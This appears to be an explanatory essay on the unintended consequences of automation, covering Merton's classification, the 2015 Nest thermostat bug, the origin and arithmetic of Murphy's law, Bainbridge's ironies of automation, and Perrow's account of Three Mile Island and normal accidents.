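# Unintended consequences of handing control to automated systems

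## Unintended consequences, automation and the ways trouble accumulates

An unintended consequence is an effect that an action was not meant to have, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Automation here means having a machine or program do all or part of a task that a person did before. Like any other change in how people work, it has unintended consequences. It often also transfers control, which is the authority and ability to choose and carry out the actions that keep a process where it should be. Chemical plants, airlines, carmakers, hospitals, stock exchanges and cloud services have all handed some control to machines. Companies now hand more of it to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Some of the resulting effects stay small and separate, but others may build on one another. People who study accidents disagree about how much this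 happens and how much of it can be foreseen.

A household thermostat automates a job that somebody in the house used to do, noticing the cold and turning up the heating. In December 2015 Nest, a thermostat company in the same corporate group as Google, sent out a software update with a bug that drained the thermostat's battery until the device shut down. According to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016), the bug did not appear until January. Nick Bilton, a New York Times writer, had set his thermostat to 70°F (21°C) for the night. In his account, which appears in NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a crying baby woke him and his wife at 4 a.m.; the thermostat was off and the baby's room was at 64°F (18°C). Green Building Advisor's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Homeowners Cold* quotes another owner, whose two Nests both shut down and who woke in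 a 60°F (16°C) house with no way to turn the heat up by hand.

Nobody at Nest wanted this. The number of homes that went cold is unclear. Bilton wrote of "an untold number of customers", but Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, called him one of "a select few people".

### Merton's account

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave unintended consequences their standard treatment in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He warned that an unforeseen effect need not be bad. For example, a family that buys a thermostat to save fuel may find that the pipes no longer freeze while it is away. This matters for automation because investigators write reports about crashes and outages but not about unexpected benefits, so accident reports alone cannot show whether handing over control did more harm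 than good.

Merton then raised two problems of method, one of which is how to trace an effect to an action. He held that an action's consequences are, strictly, only what would not have happened without it, which is hard to establish. For example, he asked how much of the spread of organised crime in the United States was due to Prohibition.

Smart thermostats pose the same problem. Many lower the heating overnight and raise it again in the morning, so thousands of heating systems run hard at the same hour. Utility Dive reports that Cornell University researchers, using data from smart thermostats, found a daily average morning peak 40% higher than in earlier estimates of heating demand, which had left out these automatic night-time reductions. The mechanism is plausible, but the data came from owners who volunteered them, and people who buy a smart thermostat and share its records may have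 different houses and habits from their neighbours. To know how much of the 40% the thermostats caused, one would need to know how the same homes would have been heated under manual control. Max Zhang, a co-author, says the peak is not yet a problem for the electricity grid because few homes have electric heat pumps.

Merton's other problem is how to establish the purpose of an action, since people adjust their accounts afterwards. He recalled the horseman who, thrown from his horse, declared that he was "simply dismounting". Similarly, a firm that automates a control room and then cuts the staff may describe the cuts as planned or as an unlucky side effect, depending on who is asking. Engineers can establish purpose somewhat more easily than sociologists, because a specification written before the event records at least part of what the designers wanted.

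He named five sources of unanticipated consequences. One is ignorance, which covers both what nobody could have known and what somebody could have found out with more time and money than the decision seemed to justify. The Nest bug is an example of ignorance, since it lay dormant for weeks and a longer trial might have caught it.

One kind of error is assuming that what worked before will work again. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of looking for hazards before an accident, gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On a road, this rule catches cars that thieves are towing away, but on a ferry every parked car moves with its engine off. The devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing, so the cars could not drive off at the other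 side and blocked the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived.

Merton's third source of unintended consequences is the pull of immediate interests. People want the immediate effect so much that they don't consider further ones, as when a household sets its heating to lower tonight's bill without considering demand on the grid at seven in the morning. The fourth source is basic values, which lead people to disregard further effects out of duty rather than self-interest. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift, practised as a duty, produced wealth that eroded the austerity. The last source is public predictions that change behaviour. Marx predicted growing misery for workers under capitalism, and on Merton's reading this prediction spurred workers to organise, which slowed the trend.

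These sources of unintended consequences differ in how much can be done about them. More testing and better analysis reduce ignorance and error, but they do little about a manager who could look further and has a reason not to. Public predictions raise a different difficulty, because when people heed a warning and prevent an accident, there is no accident to prove the warning was right.

Merton's list of sources is a classification, not a tested theory. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, found that later sociologists accepted it, extended it, absorbed it into their own schemes, changed its subject or replaced it with another author's classification, mostly without referring to one another. The number of sources is also unsettled, since Mica lists complexity alongside ignorance, while Merton treated it as one of the reasons for ignorance.

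### Unintended and unanticipated

Merton's title uses the word "unanticipated". Many later writers replaced it with "unintended" as though the words meant the same thing, and the political scientist Frank de Zwart objected to this in *Unintended but Not Unanticipated Consequences* (2015). People can foresee and accept a side effect without intending it. A doctor who prescribes a drug that causes drowsiness, for example, expects the drowsiness but does not intend it. Treating the two words as synonyms makes people who knowingly accepted a harm look as if they had failed to foresee it.

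Engineers make the same distinction when they define an accident. In 1995, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined it as an event that is undesired and unplanned "(but not necessarily unexpected)", in a passage that Ladkin quotes.

Whether someone anticipated an effect also depends on how specifically it is described. Nest presumably did not foresee that this update would drain batteries in January. But any software company knows that some update will eventually carry a serious bug, and it keeps sending updates because old software has faults too. The cold houses were therefore unanticipated as a result of this particular update, but an accepted risk when described more generally as the result of a serious bug in some update. Claims that an accident was "unforeseeable" often depend on which description the speaker has chosen.

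### Degrees of automation

Definitions of automation have shifted since the 1950s. *Lessons Lost*, a review of automation in aviation, traces them from a 1956 definition about replacing man by machine to a 1991 one about a process that controls a task "without human intervention". Both sound all-or-nothing, but an aircraft can be partly automated, and most current definitions allow for this. *Automation*, a chapter in a recent textbook on how people use computers, applies the word to a machine that does, partly or fully, what a person did or could conceivably do.

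The most widely used way of describing the parts comes from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) they divided a task into four stages. For a thermostat these are:

- acquiring information (a sensor reads the room temperature);
- analysing it (a program compares the reading with the target, or estimates how long the house takes to warm up);
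- selecting an action (the program picks the moment to start heating);
- carrying the action out (a switch turns the heating on).

A designer can automate each of the four stages (sensing, analysing, deciding and acting) to a different degree. A smoke alarm senses and analyses on its own but leaves the decision and the action to whoever hears it. Parasuraman and his colleagues described these degrees with a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in 1978. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Halfway up, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top, it acts on its own and ignores the person.

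Their paper was partly advice to designers, and proposed judging any choice of stage and level first by its effects on people's workload, understanding of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too much, and skills.

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that there is a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and what observers find. Much of the supporting evidence comes from constrained, artificial tasks, which both sides want the field to move away from. The stages are still useful for saying exactly what a person has handed over, but much less useful for predicting what the person will then do.

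### Failure, hazard and accident

A component failure occurs when a part or program does not do what its specification says. The Nest thermostats failed in this sense, since they were supposed to keep a battery charged and a house warm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if outside conditions are unfavourable. A dead thermostat is not a hazard in July, but in January it leaves a house getting colder. Whether that ends in burst pipes or just a bad night depends on the weather and on who is asleep inside. An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm or loss. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* defines loss broadly to include environmental pollution, a failed mission and damage to a company's reputation, as well as injury and death.

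Failures and hazards only partly overlap. A car travelling too fast on an icy road is a hazard even if every part works. The Washington ferries had an accident, in the broad sense of a loss, although no component failed and each anti-theft device worked as designed. The morning peak in heating demand is similar, on a larger scale, because the trouble comes from thousands of working thermostats doing the same thing at once. Cornell avoids sudden surges in its graduate housing by starting the heat pumps after a randomised delay, according to Utility Dive. The delay changes how the heat pumps work together, which making each one more reliable would not have done.

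Many safety methods try to anticipate accidents by listing a system's parts and asking how each might break. Leveson and Thomas argue that such methods suited the electromechanical systems of the past but miss much of what goes wrong in systems full of software. They advocate a rival method and chose their examples to support their argument. The examples show that accidents can happen without any part failing, but not what share of accidents happen this way.

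### Three ways in which trouble accumulates

Trouble accumulates most simply through repetition. A machine may repeat a task thousands of times a day where a person would do it a few times, or a million copies of the machine may do it at once. If each use carries the same small risk, more use brings more accidents. Suppose that one thermostat in 10,000 fails each winter. A country with a million thermostats will see about a hundred failures, while a single street will probably never see one. A rising number of accidents is therefore poor evidence that safety is falling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call for comparing accident rates for a given activity over a common period of operation.

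The failure rate used in the multiplication is often a guess. According to Leveson and Thomas, the maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Multiplying is also misleading when one cause can make many copies fail together. A hundred thermostats wearing out in different weeks are a nuisance, but the Nest bug reached many homes through one update. The owner with two thermostats apparently lost both to it, so the second gave no protection.

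Trouble also accumulates when one failure sets off others, as happened with one of the 787 batteries. The aircraft had a system that moved valves to clear smoke after a battery malfunction. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves did not move and the smoke had no effective way out of the cabin.

A chain of problems can start without a failure. *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) describes a simulated population of cooling devices with thermostats, which together draw a steady 60 megawatts because only some of them run at any moment. Switching them all off for ten minutes lets many rooms warm above their upper limit. When thermostat control resumes, far more devices start than were running before, and demand climbs past 100 megawatts. Engineers call this cold load pickup. On a real grid, a surge of that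 size could overload equipment that the original interruption didn't affect. How far the problems spread depends partly on tight coupling, which means there is so little slack between parts that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

Accident investigators can often trace how each failure led to the next, so their reports are good evidence that such chains occur. But investigators rarely write a report about a fault that led to no others, so it is hard to tell from the reports how often faults set off a chain.

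The last way trouble accumulates is that people become less able to notice it and recover from it. For example, a household that used to run its heating by hand might, after ten winters with a thermostat, no longer check the temperature or remember how to work the boiler without it. The thermostat fails no more often than in its first winter, but each failure now lasts longer and does more damage. The family checks the thermostat too little because it has usually worked, which researchers call automation complacency, and has lost an ability through lack of practice, which they call skill decay. The Nest owner who could not turn the heat up by hand had a different problem. The design had never provided a way to do so, and practice would not have helped.

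This decline is the hardest of the three to observe because a lost skill has no visible effect until the automation stops, while the first two leave something to count or reconstruct. Researchers can observe people failing to check a machine in a single afternoon's experiment. To measure a loss that takes years, they need to follow the same people for years or find a good record of how well those people did the job before the machine arrived, and few workplaces kept one.

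## Murphy's law: its origin, its arithmetic and its use in design

Engineers had a saying about repetition and trouble as far back as the age of steamships. Its modern form is Murphy's law: anything that can go wrong will go wrong. This is literally false, since most things that could go wrong on a given day don't. But it is nearly true when a machine repeats an action often enough, and some engineers treat it as a serious design rule.

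### The rocket sled

In the late 1940s the US Air Force wanted to know how violent a crash a pilot could survive. Aircraft designers assumed a limit of 18 G, or eighteen times the force of gravity. John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested the assumption at Muroc, a desert base in California that later became Edwards Air Force Base. He strapped first a dummy and then himself to a rocket sled, which ran down half a mile of railway track at around 200 miles an hour and stopped in less than a second. Within a few months he had endured nearly 35 G. More than fifty years later, in *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 1 of 4)*, Nick Spark interviewed David Hill, who had run the equipment that collected the sled's data.

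George Nichols, the project manager, gave a more detailed account in *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 2 of 4)*. Captain Edward Murphy, an engineer from another Air Force centre, arrived with strain gauges, which measure how far metal bends or stretches. The gauges would be fixed to the harness clamps to measure the bending as the sled stopped, so that the team could calculate the G-force. Murphy was leaving the next day and wanted the team to fit them at once. Nichols wanted to calibrate them first, but Stapp preferred to take a chance. The team ran the sled with a chimpanzee aboard, and the gauges recorded a flat line at zero.

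The gauges could be wired to measure the bending, or to cancel it out and measure the tension in the strap, which was useless for working out the G-force. Somebody had wired all four the wrong way.

Spark remarks that the technician had an even chance of getting each gauge right, so getting all four wrong looks like terrible luck. The odds of that were 1 in 16 if the errors were independent. But a technician who misread the drawing once would wire every gauge wrongly. Murphy's own account seems to support this explanation. In an old taped radio interview, which Spark describes in *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 4 of 4)*, Murphy says that he made accurate drawings but never told the builders that the gauges had to go in only one direction.

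The witnesses agree that the gauges could be fitted in two ways, one of them useless, but they disagree about almost everything else. Hill thought that one of his own assistants had fitted the gauges backwards at the track, while Nichols said that they had arrived miswired. Nichols remembered four gauges and a minor loss of data, while Murphy remembered six gauges and Stapp risking his life on a ride that recorded nothing. According to Nichols, Murphy said of his assistant that if the man had any way of making a mistake, he would, and the team turned the remark into a law partly to mock Murphy. Murphy recalled Stapp naming the law but could not remember his own exact words. The witnesses were old men recalling a few days in the 1940s, and Nichols and Murphy had quarrelled over the credit.

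### An older saying and two readings of it

The principle was not new. *Murphy's Law* (2022), a history of the phrase, quotes Alfred Holt, who wrote in a review of steam shipping in 1877–78 that anything that can go wrong at sea generally does "sooner or later". The name may also be older than the failed sled run. It first appears in print in 1951, in a study by Anne Roe, where a physicist says he heard it from an architect. In a comment on Language Log's *Which Murphy?*, Stephen Goranson dates Roe's interview to early 1949, before the run. The post describes another possible namesake, Orlando Murphy, who worked on a secret telephone system at Bell Labs during the war, but the claim is based on an essay by a colleague's son.

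Hill recalled that the saying reached the public at a press conference a few weeks after the failure. A reporter asked Stapp why nobody had been severely hurt, and he replied that the team did all its work with Murphy's law in mind, which meant thinking through every possibility before a test. No researcher has found a record of this. According to World Wide Words, Barry Popik of the American Dialect Society searched the archives of the time and found no reference. If Stapp did say it, his team had not always worked that way, since on Nichols's account he was the one who had skipped the calibration.

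Nichols insisted that people misquote the law. His version is "If it can happen, it will happen", and he used it as an instruction to ask, for each part of a system, whether the system would still do its job if that part failed. A part whose failure alone disables the system is a single point of failure. The usual remedy is redundancy, a second means of doing the job in case the first fails. The popular version means nearly the same thing, but it sounds more like a complaint about fate and gives people no particular reason to check the system. The versions differ mostly in when people use them, and Nichols's belongs before a test, when there is still time to make changes.

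Murphy quarrelled with Nichols but seems to have agreed with him here. He later designed escape systems for pilots, and according to *The Science of Murphy's Law* (Matthews, 1999), he came to loathe the "frivolous" reading and thought the law an excellent philosophy for engineers whose mistakes could kill people.

### When the law is nearly true

Goranson thinks there was no original Murphy and that the saying grew out of a line by the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. In 1866 De Morgan wrote that whatever can happen will happen "if we make trials enough". That condition makes the saying a matter of arithmetic, since the more trials there are, the more likely a possible event is to happen at least once.

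Suppose that an action fails with probability *p*, and that each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts in a row all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In an invented example, a clerk approves 50 payments a day and gets one in a million wrong. Over a year, or 18,250 payments, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1.8%. The clerk would have to work for 38 years before a mistake became more likely than not. The firm then brings in an equally accurate program that approves 50,000 payments a day. A mistake becomes more likely than not within two weeks. Over a year the firm should expect about 18 mistakes, and its chance of having none is roughly 1 in 84 million.

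The extra mistakes come only from the extra payments, which presumably also brought the firm more business. Even a program ten times as accurate as the clerk would have about an 84% chance of making at least one mistake in the year.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is a poor description of a program that makes the same mistake on every payment of a certain kind. It also needs a value for *p*, which Murphy's law doesn't provide. Without *p*, there is no time by which a failure must occur, so no observation can count against the law. Even a machine that has never failed could still fail later.

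### What a clean record shows

A record without failures is evidence against a high *p*, because a high failure rate would make a long clean run unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. After *n* trials with no failures, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large. This result is called the rule of three.

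Doctors use the rule of three because many complications are rare and many studies are small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, and advise them to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out a rate above about 3%, but a rate of 3% would still be high for a fatal complication.

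The clerk's year without a mistake gives a bound of about 1 in 6,000, far short of one in a million. Supporting the one-in-a-million figure from the record alone would take three million payments without an error, which the clerk would need 164 years to process and the program 60 days. So automation on a large scale makes rare mistakes more frequent, but also much easier to measure. Aircraft parts, like the clerk, build up a record too slowly to support such low estimates. By the same rule, supporting the estimate that a Boeing 787 battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours would have taken 30 million hours without a venting, which nobody could have collected before the aircraft entered service.

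The bound is a worst case, and treating it as an estimate is a mistake. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and it can make some of them look more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when several bounds are added together. If ten parts have each passed 300 tests, the bound for each part is 1%, and adding the bounds suggests that the whole assembly might fail nearly one time in ten. But if the ten failure rates added up to even 1%, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be only about 5%. The combined record therefore supports a bound of 1% for the whole assembly, provided the parts fail independently.

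No formula can correct for the difference between test conditions and real use. Three hundred successful trials in a warm laboratory are weak evidence that a system will work in cold weather. The best-known test of Murphy's law had this flaw.

### Falling toast

For a 1991 television programme, the BBC had people toss buttered bread into the air 300 times, and it landed butter-side down no more often than chance would predict. The natural conclusion was that bread only seems to land butter-side down more often because people remember those landings and forget the others.

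The physicist Robert Matthews thought this was the wrong experiment, because toast at breakfast slides off a plate or a table and nobody tosses it. Matthews (1995), in *Tumbling toast, Murphy's Law and the fundamental constants*, worked out what happens next. The slice starts flat, butter up, and tips once its centre of gravity is just past the edge. Gravity turns it about the edge until it slips off, and it keeps spinning at about the same rate on the way down. To land butter-side up it must get through at least three-quarters of a turn before it reaches the floor. Its rate of spin ω is given by

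ω² = (6*g*/*a*) × [η/(1 + 3η²)] × sin φ

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *a* is half the length of the slice, φ is the angle at which it slips off, and η is the distance of its centre past the edge, as a fraction of *a*.

For a 10 cm slice and a 75 cm table, Matthews calculated that η would have to be more than 0.06 for the toast to land butter-side up. He then slid toast over the edge of a kitchen board and found that it fell when η was about 0.015, with its centre less than a millimetre past the edge. At that value, even a slice that is already vertical when it leaves the table makes just under another quarter-turn in the third of a second or so it takes to fall, so it turns about halfway over and lands butter-side down. The butter's weight hardly matters, at about 4 g on a 35 g slice. A table about 3 metres high would prevent a butter-side-down landing, as would swiping the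 toast off the table too fast for it to tip.

Six years later, the butter manufacturer Lurpak ran a larger test for him as a schools project. Matthews (2001), in *Breakfast at Murphy's (or why the toast lands butter-side down)*, reported that more than 1,000 children had let toast slide off plates more than 21,000 times. In almost 10,000 ordinary drops, it landed butter-side down 62% of the time. Toast with no butter, only a letter B on one side, landed B-side down 58% of the time. In more than 2,000 drops from above 8 feet (2.4 m), the figure fell to 47%.

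Matthews called this complete agreement with his theory, which overstates it a little. The 62% is too far from half to be chance, and the drop to 47% from a height is good evidence that he had the mechanism right. But he had expected toast from that height to land butter-side up significantly more often than down, and only 53% did. The children also counted and reported their own results, and they presumably knew the saying. Even at 62%, toast lands butter-side up more than a third of the time, so "will go wrong" is an exaggeration.

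With toast, the bad outcome really is more likely, for a physical reason, but other supposed cases of Murphy's law may have no such reason. After his paper came out, people asked Matthews (1997) why the weather is always worse at weekends and why cars break down on the way to important meetings. People soon forget a breakdown on the way to the shops but retell one on the way to a job interview, so breakdowns can seem more common on important trips even if they happen at the same rate on every trip.

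Both explanations can be true at once. People say the heating always fails on the coldest night of the year. They would remember a failure on that night anyway, but a boiler also works hardest in the coldest weather and may fail more often then. Only a record of every night, including nights when the heating worked, would show how much of the pattern is real.

### Designing for the mistake

By 1956 aviation safety magazines were printing a narrower version of the law: if a mechanic can install an aircraft part incorrectly, someone will. That November *Approach*, the US Navy's safety magazine, described a case that *Murphy's Law* reproduces. The pilot of an A4D jet was at 1,000 feet when a pilot in another aircraft radioed that there were flames around the rear of an A4D's fuselage. He shut down the engine and landed. Someone had placed a rubber sealing ring in the engine's fuel control against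 the face of a cover instead of in its groove, a quarter of an inch away. Two other models of aircraft with the same engine had had similar fires. When the same mistake turns up in several aircraft, retraining one mechanic won't do much, because it is still possible to install the ring in the wrong place.

The alternative is what Matthews calls "defensive" design, in which the designer tries to foresee and counter people's blunders. The clearest example is a connector that fits only one way. A SIM card has one corner cut off, so it sits properly in its tray in only one position. If Murphy had designed his gauges to fit their mountings in only one direction, the builders would not have needed the instruction he forgot to give.

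Training and checking make *p* smaller, but the mistake still becomes likely when *n* is large enough. A shape that rules out the mistake brings *p* for that mistake to zero, or close to zero if somebody is willing to use force, so the number of repetitions hardly matters. Software can sometimes do the same. A payment program that cannot pay accounts outside an approved list will not send money to one because of a typing error, though it can still pay the wrong account on the list.

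Designers can't remove every mistake, so they also use redundancy. If a sensor fails once in a thousand uses, two such sensors fail together once in a million, but only if their failures are independent. Murphy's gauges could not back one another up because they all shared the same fault. In Nichols's account, other instruments on the sled saved the data because they did not share that fault. The result was worse on the dummy's first run, when the main and emergency brakes both failed and the sled shot off into the desert.

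Holt had already noticed another problem with spare equipment on steamships. He wrote that machinery meant for exceptional use was "rarely available when wanted" and needed extra care. He also thought that having it made engineers less inclined to attend to the essentials. He gave no figures, but his reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An unused backup can break without anyone noticing, leaving the ship without the protection it appears to have. Regular testing reduces that risk but takes up the engineers' time.

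### Where the law gives no guidance

Murphy's law gives no way to rank dangers. A payment program might print the wrong date on a statement, pay a bill twice or send the payroll to a stranger. All of these can happen, so according to the law all of them will. A programmer with a month to prevent such errors needs another way to find out which are most likely and which would do the most harm.

Murphy's law also gives no way to judge how much a precaution is worth. Calibrating the gauges would have taken Stapp's team some time. If Nichols remembered correctly, skipping it wasted one run with a chimpanzee and lost some data that the team didn't much need, so Stapp's gamble was arguably reasonable. If Murphy remembered correctly, Stapp went through a dangerous ride for nothing, and the gamble was a bad one. The law leads to the same advice in both cases. If the team had followed that advice without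 limit, they would never have run the sled, because there was always one more thing to check.

Nichols's question, whether the system still works if this part fails, considers one failure at a time. It is a good way to find a single point of failure, but it is less useful when two faults do harm only in combination, because each part passes the test on its own. It also misses problems that arise when every part is working, as on the Washington ferries.

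## Theories of how automation creates failures and lets them combine

Murphy's law cannot explain why the chance of a failure should change when a machine takes over a task, or why several small failures should combine in one accident. Many of the theories that try to explain these things appeared in the years after March 1979, when a reactor partly melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators had made mistakes, and Strauch (2017) recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems altogether.

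### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing mainly about continuous and batch industrial processes, argued that removing operators would not remove human error. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of their work as possible, but they build their own mistakes into the plant. They also can't automate everything, so operators keep the tasks that were too difficult to automate, which may be an odd assortment that nobody planned as a job. Mostly, operators have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

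Bainbridge cited research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy a number without taking it in. If the computer also decides faster than a person can, using more information, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This still relies on human judgement, which the owners may have bought the computer to replace because it was not good enough for the job.

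Suppose an operator does notice something wrong with the temperature in a chemical plant. An operator who controls it by hand every day brings it smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects too hard and overshoots the other way. Bainbridge pointed out that a skilled operator can become unskilled just by spending long enough watching the automation. The temperature swings also hide the original fault, because the operator cannot tell whether the fault or the last correction is causing them.

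An operator who has only been watching also lacks a detailed picture of what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An emergency rarely allows time for that. It also tends to need unusual actions, which require more than normal skill from an operator whose skill is below normal.

This decline can take a generation to appear, so no trial period would reveal it. In the early 1980s, former manual operators were monitoring many of the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. A plant could therefore run well for ten or twenty years, and its managers could credit the automation with results that were partly due to operators about to retire.

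Her main remedy was for operators to practice by running the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if the company rejected that idea, by using a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she argued that simulator training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses. Where stopping the process is cheap and simple, the machine should stop it automatically. Where a failure develops within seconds, only a machine can respond in time. If no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

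She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must work in a way and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Her last irony was that the plants that need human help least often may need to spend the most on training operators.

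According to Strauch, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by late 2016. The citations show its influence, but experiments on people who supervise automation are a better test of whether she was right. Her account would be doubtful if operators who had monitored a plant for years took over control as well as those who ran it by hand, or if the second generation of operators did as well as the first.

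However, her argument is consistent with a falling accident rate. Suppose that a plant run by hand goes off course 200 times a year and its operators mishandle 1% of these cases, causing two accidents. After automation, operators have to step in only four times a year, but they mishandle a quarter of the cases, causing one accident. The number of accidents has halved even though the operators are 25 times as likely to mishandle each case.

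### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), pumps in the non-nuclear part of the plant stopped sending water to the steam generators, which take heat away from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

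The indicator showed only what signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow says that the plant had installed the indicator after the same valve failed once before, and he calls this a "parsimonious" step. Perrow had prepared a paper for the presidential commission on the accident.

No instrument measured the water over the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure. That level was high even though the core was losing water. They feared that the emergency cooling water would fill the tank completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut the flow. The core overheated and partly melted. TMIA, a local campaign group, says in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and that over a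 third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

The accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, which seems to support the people who wanted to remove operators. But the automatic systems had not dealt with the stuck valve either, and somebody had to realise it was open and close a backup valve.

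Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators. Perrow replied that the company's own experts had been unsure what operators should do. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency water. The plant was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer investigated and wrote a memo suggesting a warning to other plants. Colleagues worried that keeping the water on would fill the pressuriser, and the memo circulated for months. Eventually someone asked a manager about it at the water cooler, and he said something like "it's okay, no problem" before rushing to a meeting.

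The company sent out the warning only after Three Mile Island. Several months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions and found them dangerous, and the instructions went back to something close to the old ones. This is good evidence for Perrow's claim that the right action depended on the kind of accident, which the operators could not know at the time. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, since an indicator showing the valve's real position might have prevented it.

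### Complexity and coupling

Perrow called Three Mile Island a "normal accident", meaning that certain systems will inevitably have such an accident eventually, not that these accidents are frequent. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) describes two properties that these systems share.

Perrow uses the term "interactive complexity" for systems whose parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect, often because the parts sit close together, share a component or feed back into one another. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one place can appear somewhere else. Perrow calls simpler systems, such as assembly lines, "linear". A breakdown in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

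The other property is tight coupling, which leaves no time to work out what is happening. In the Babcock & Wilcox design the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two rival designs.

The two properties can occur separately, so Perrow arranged different kinds of system in a grid:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
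| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A few small failures can combine into what Perrow calls a system accident when operators are both confused and short of time, as they may be in a nuclear plant. When a dam fails, by contrast, people can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university has plenty of unexpected interactions, but it also has time to deal with them, since students can wait while it finds a substitute for an absent teacher. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island and thinks the plant would have handled any one of them easily. Component failure accidents, in which one thing breaks with predictable results, are far more common.

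Perrow thought added safeguards could make matters worse, because each one is another part that can fail and another connection for the operators to understand. One of the four failures he identified was in a newly installed safety device. So many alarms went off that the operators had to silence some of them. The supervisor distrusted the plant's backup system for cooling the reactor because he thought it might leak. According to the publisher's description of Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system also helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown, although Perrow himself attributed that accident to large, avoidable mistakes.

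These cases all come from accidents, so they show that safeguards can do harm, but not that they do more harm than good. In 1981 Perrow expected another sixteen or so serious accidents or near-accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. His forecast is hard to check because he didn't firmly define a near-accident, but the NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant. The NRC credits better training, equipment and inspection with reducing the risk, the kinds of measures Perrow had said could not prevent normal accidents.

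Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs fast, centralised decisions by someone who can see the whole system, but if it is also complex, it needs decisions by the people nearest the trouble, who have the best chance of understanding it. Automation can respond quickly, but only to problems its designers foresaw. Perrow knew of no clear solution except redesigning the system to be simpler and more loosely coupled, which usually makes it less efficient. He was prepared to consider closing the most dangerous systems.

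### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. They concluded that the right habits could prevent system accidents. Staff worried about small failures and distrusted simple explanations. The people with the relevant knowledge took over decisions in a crisis, and on a carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing.

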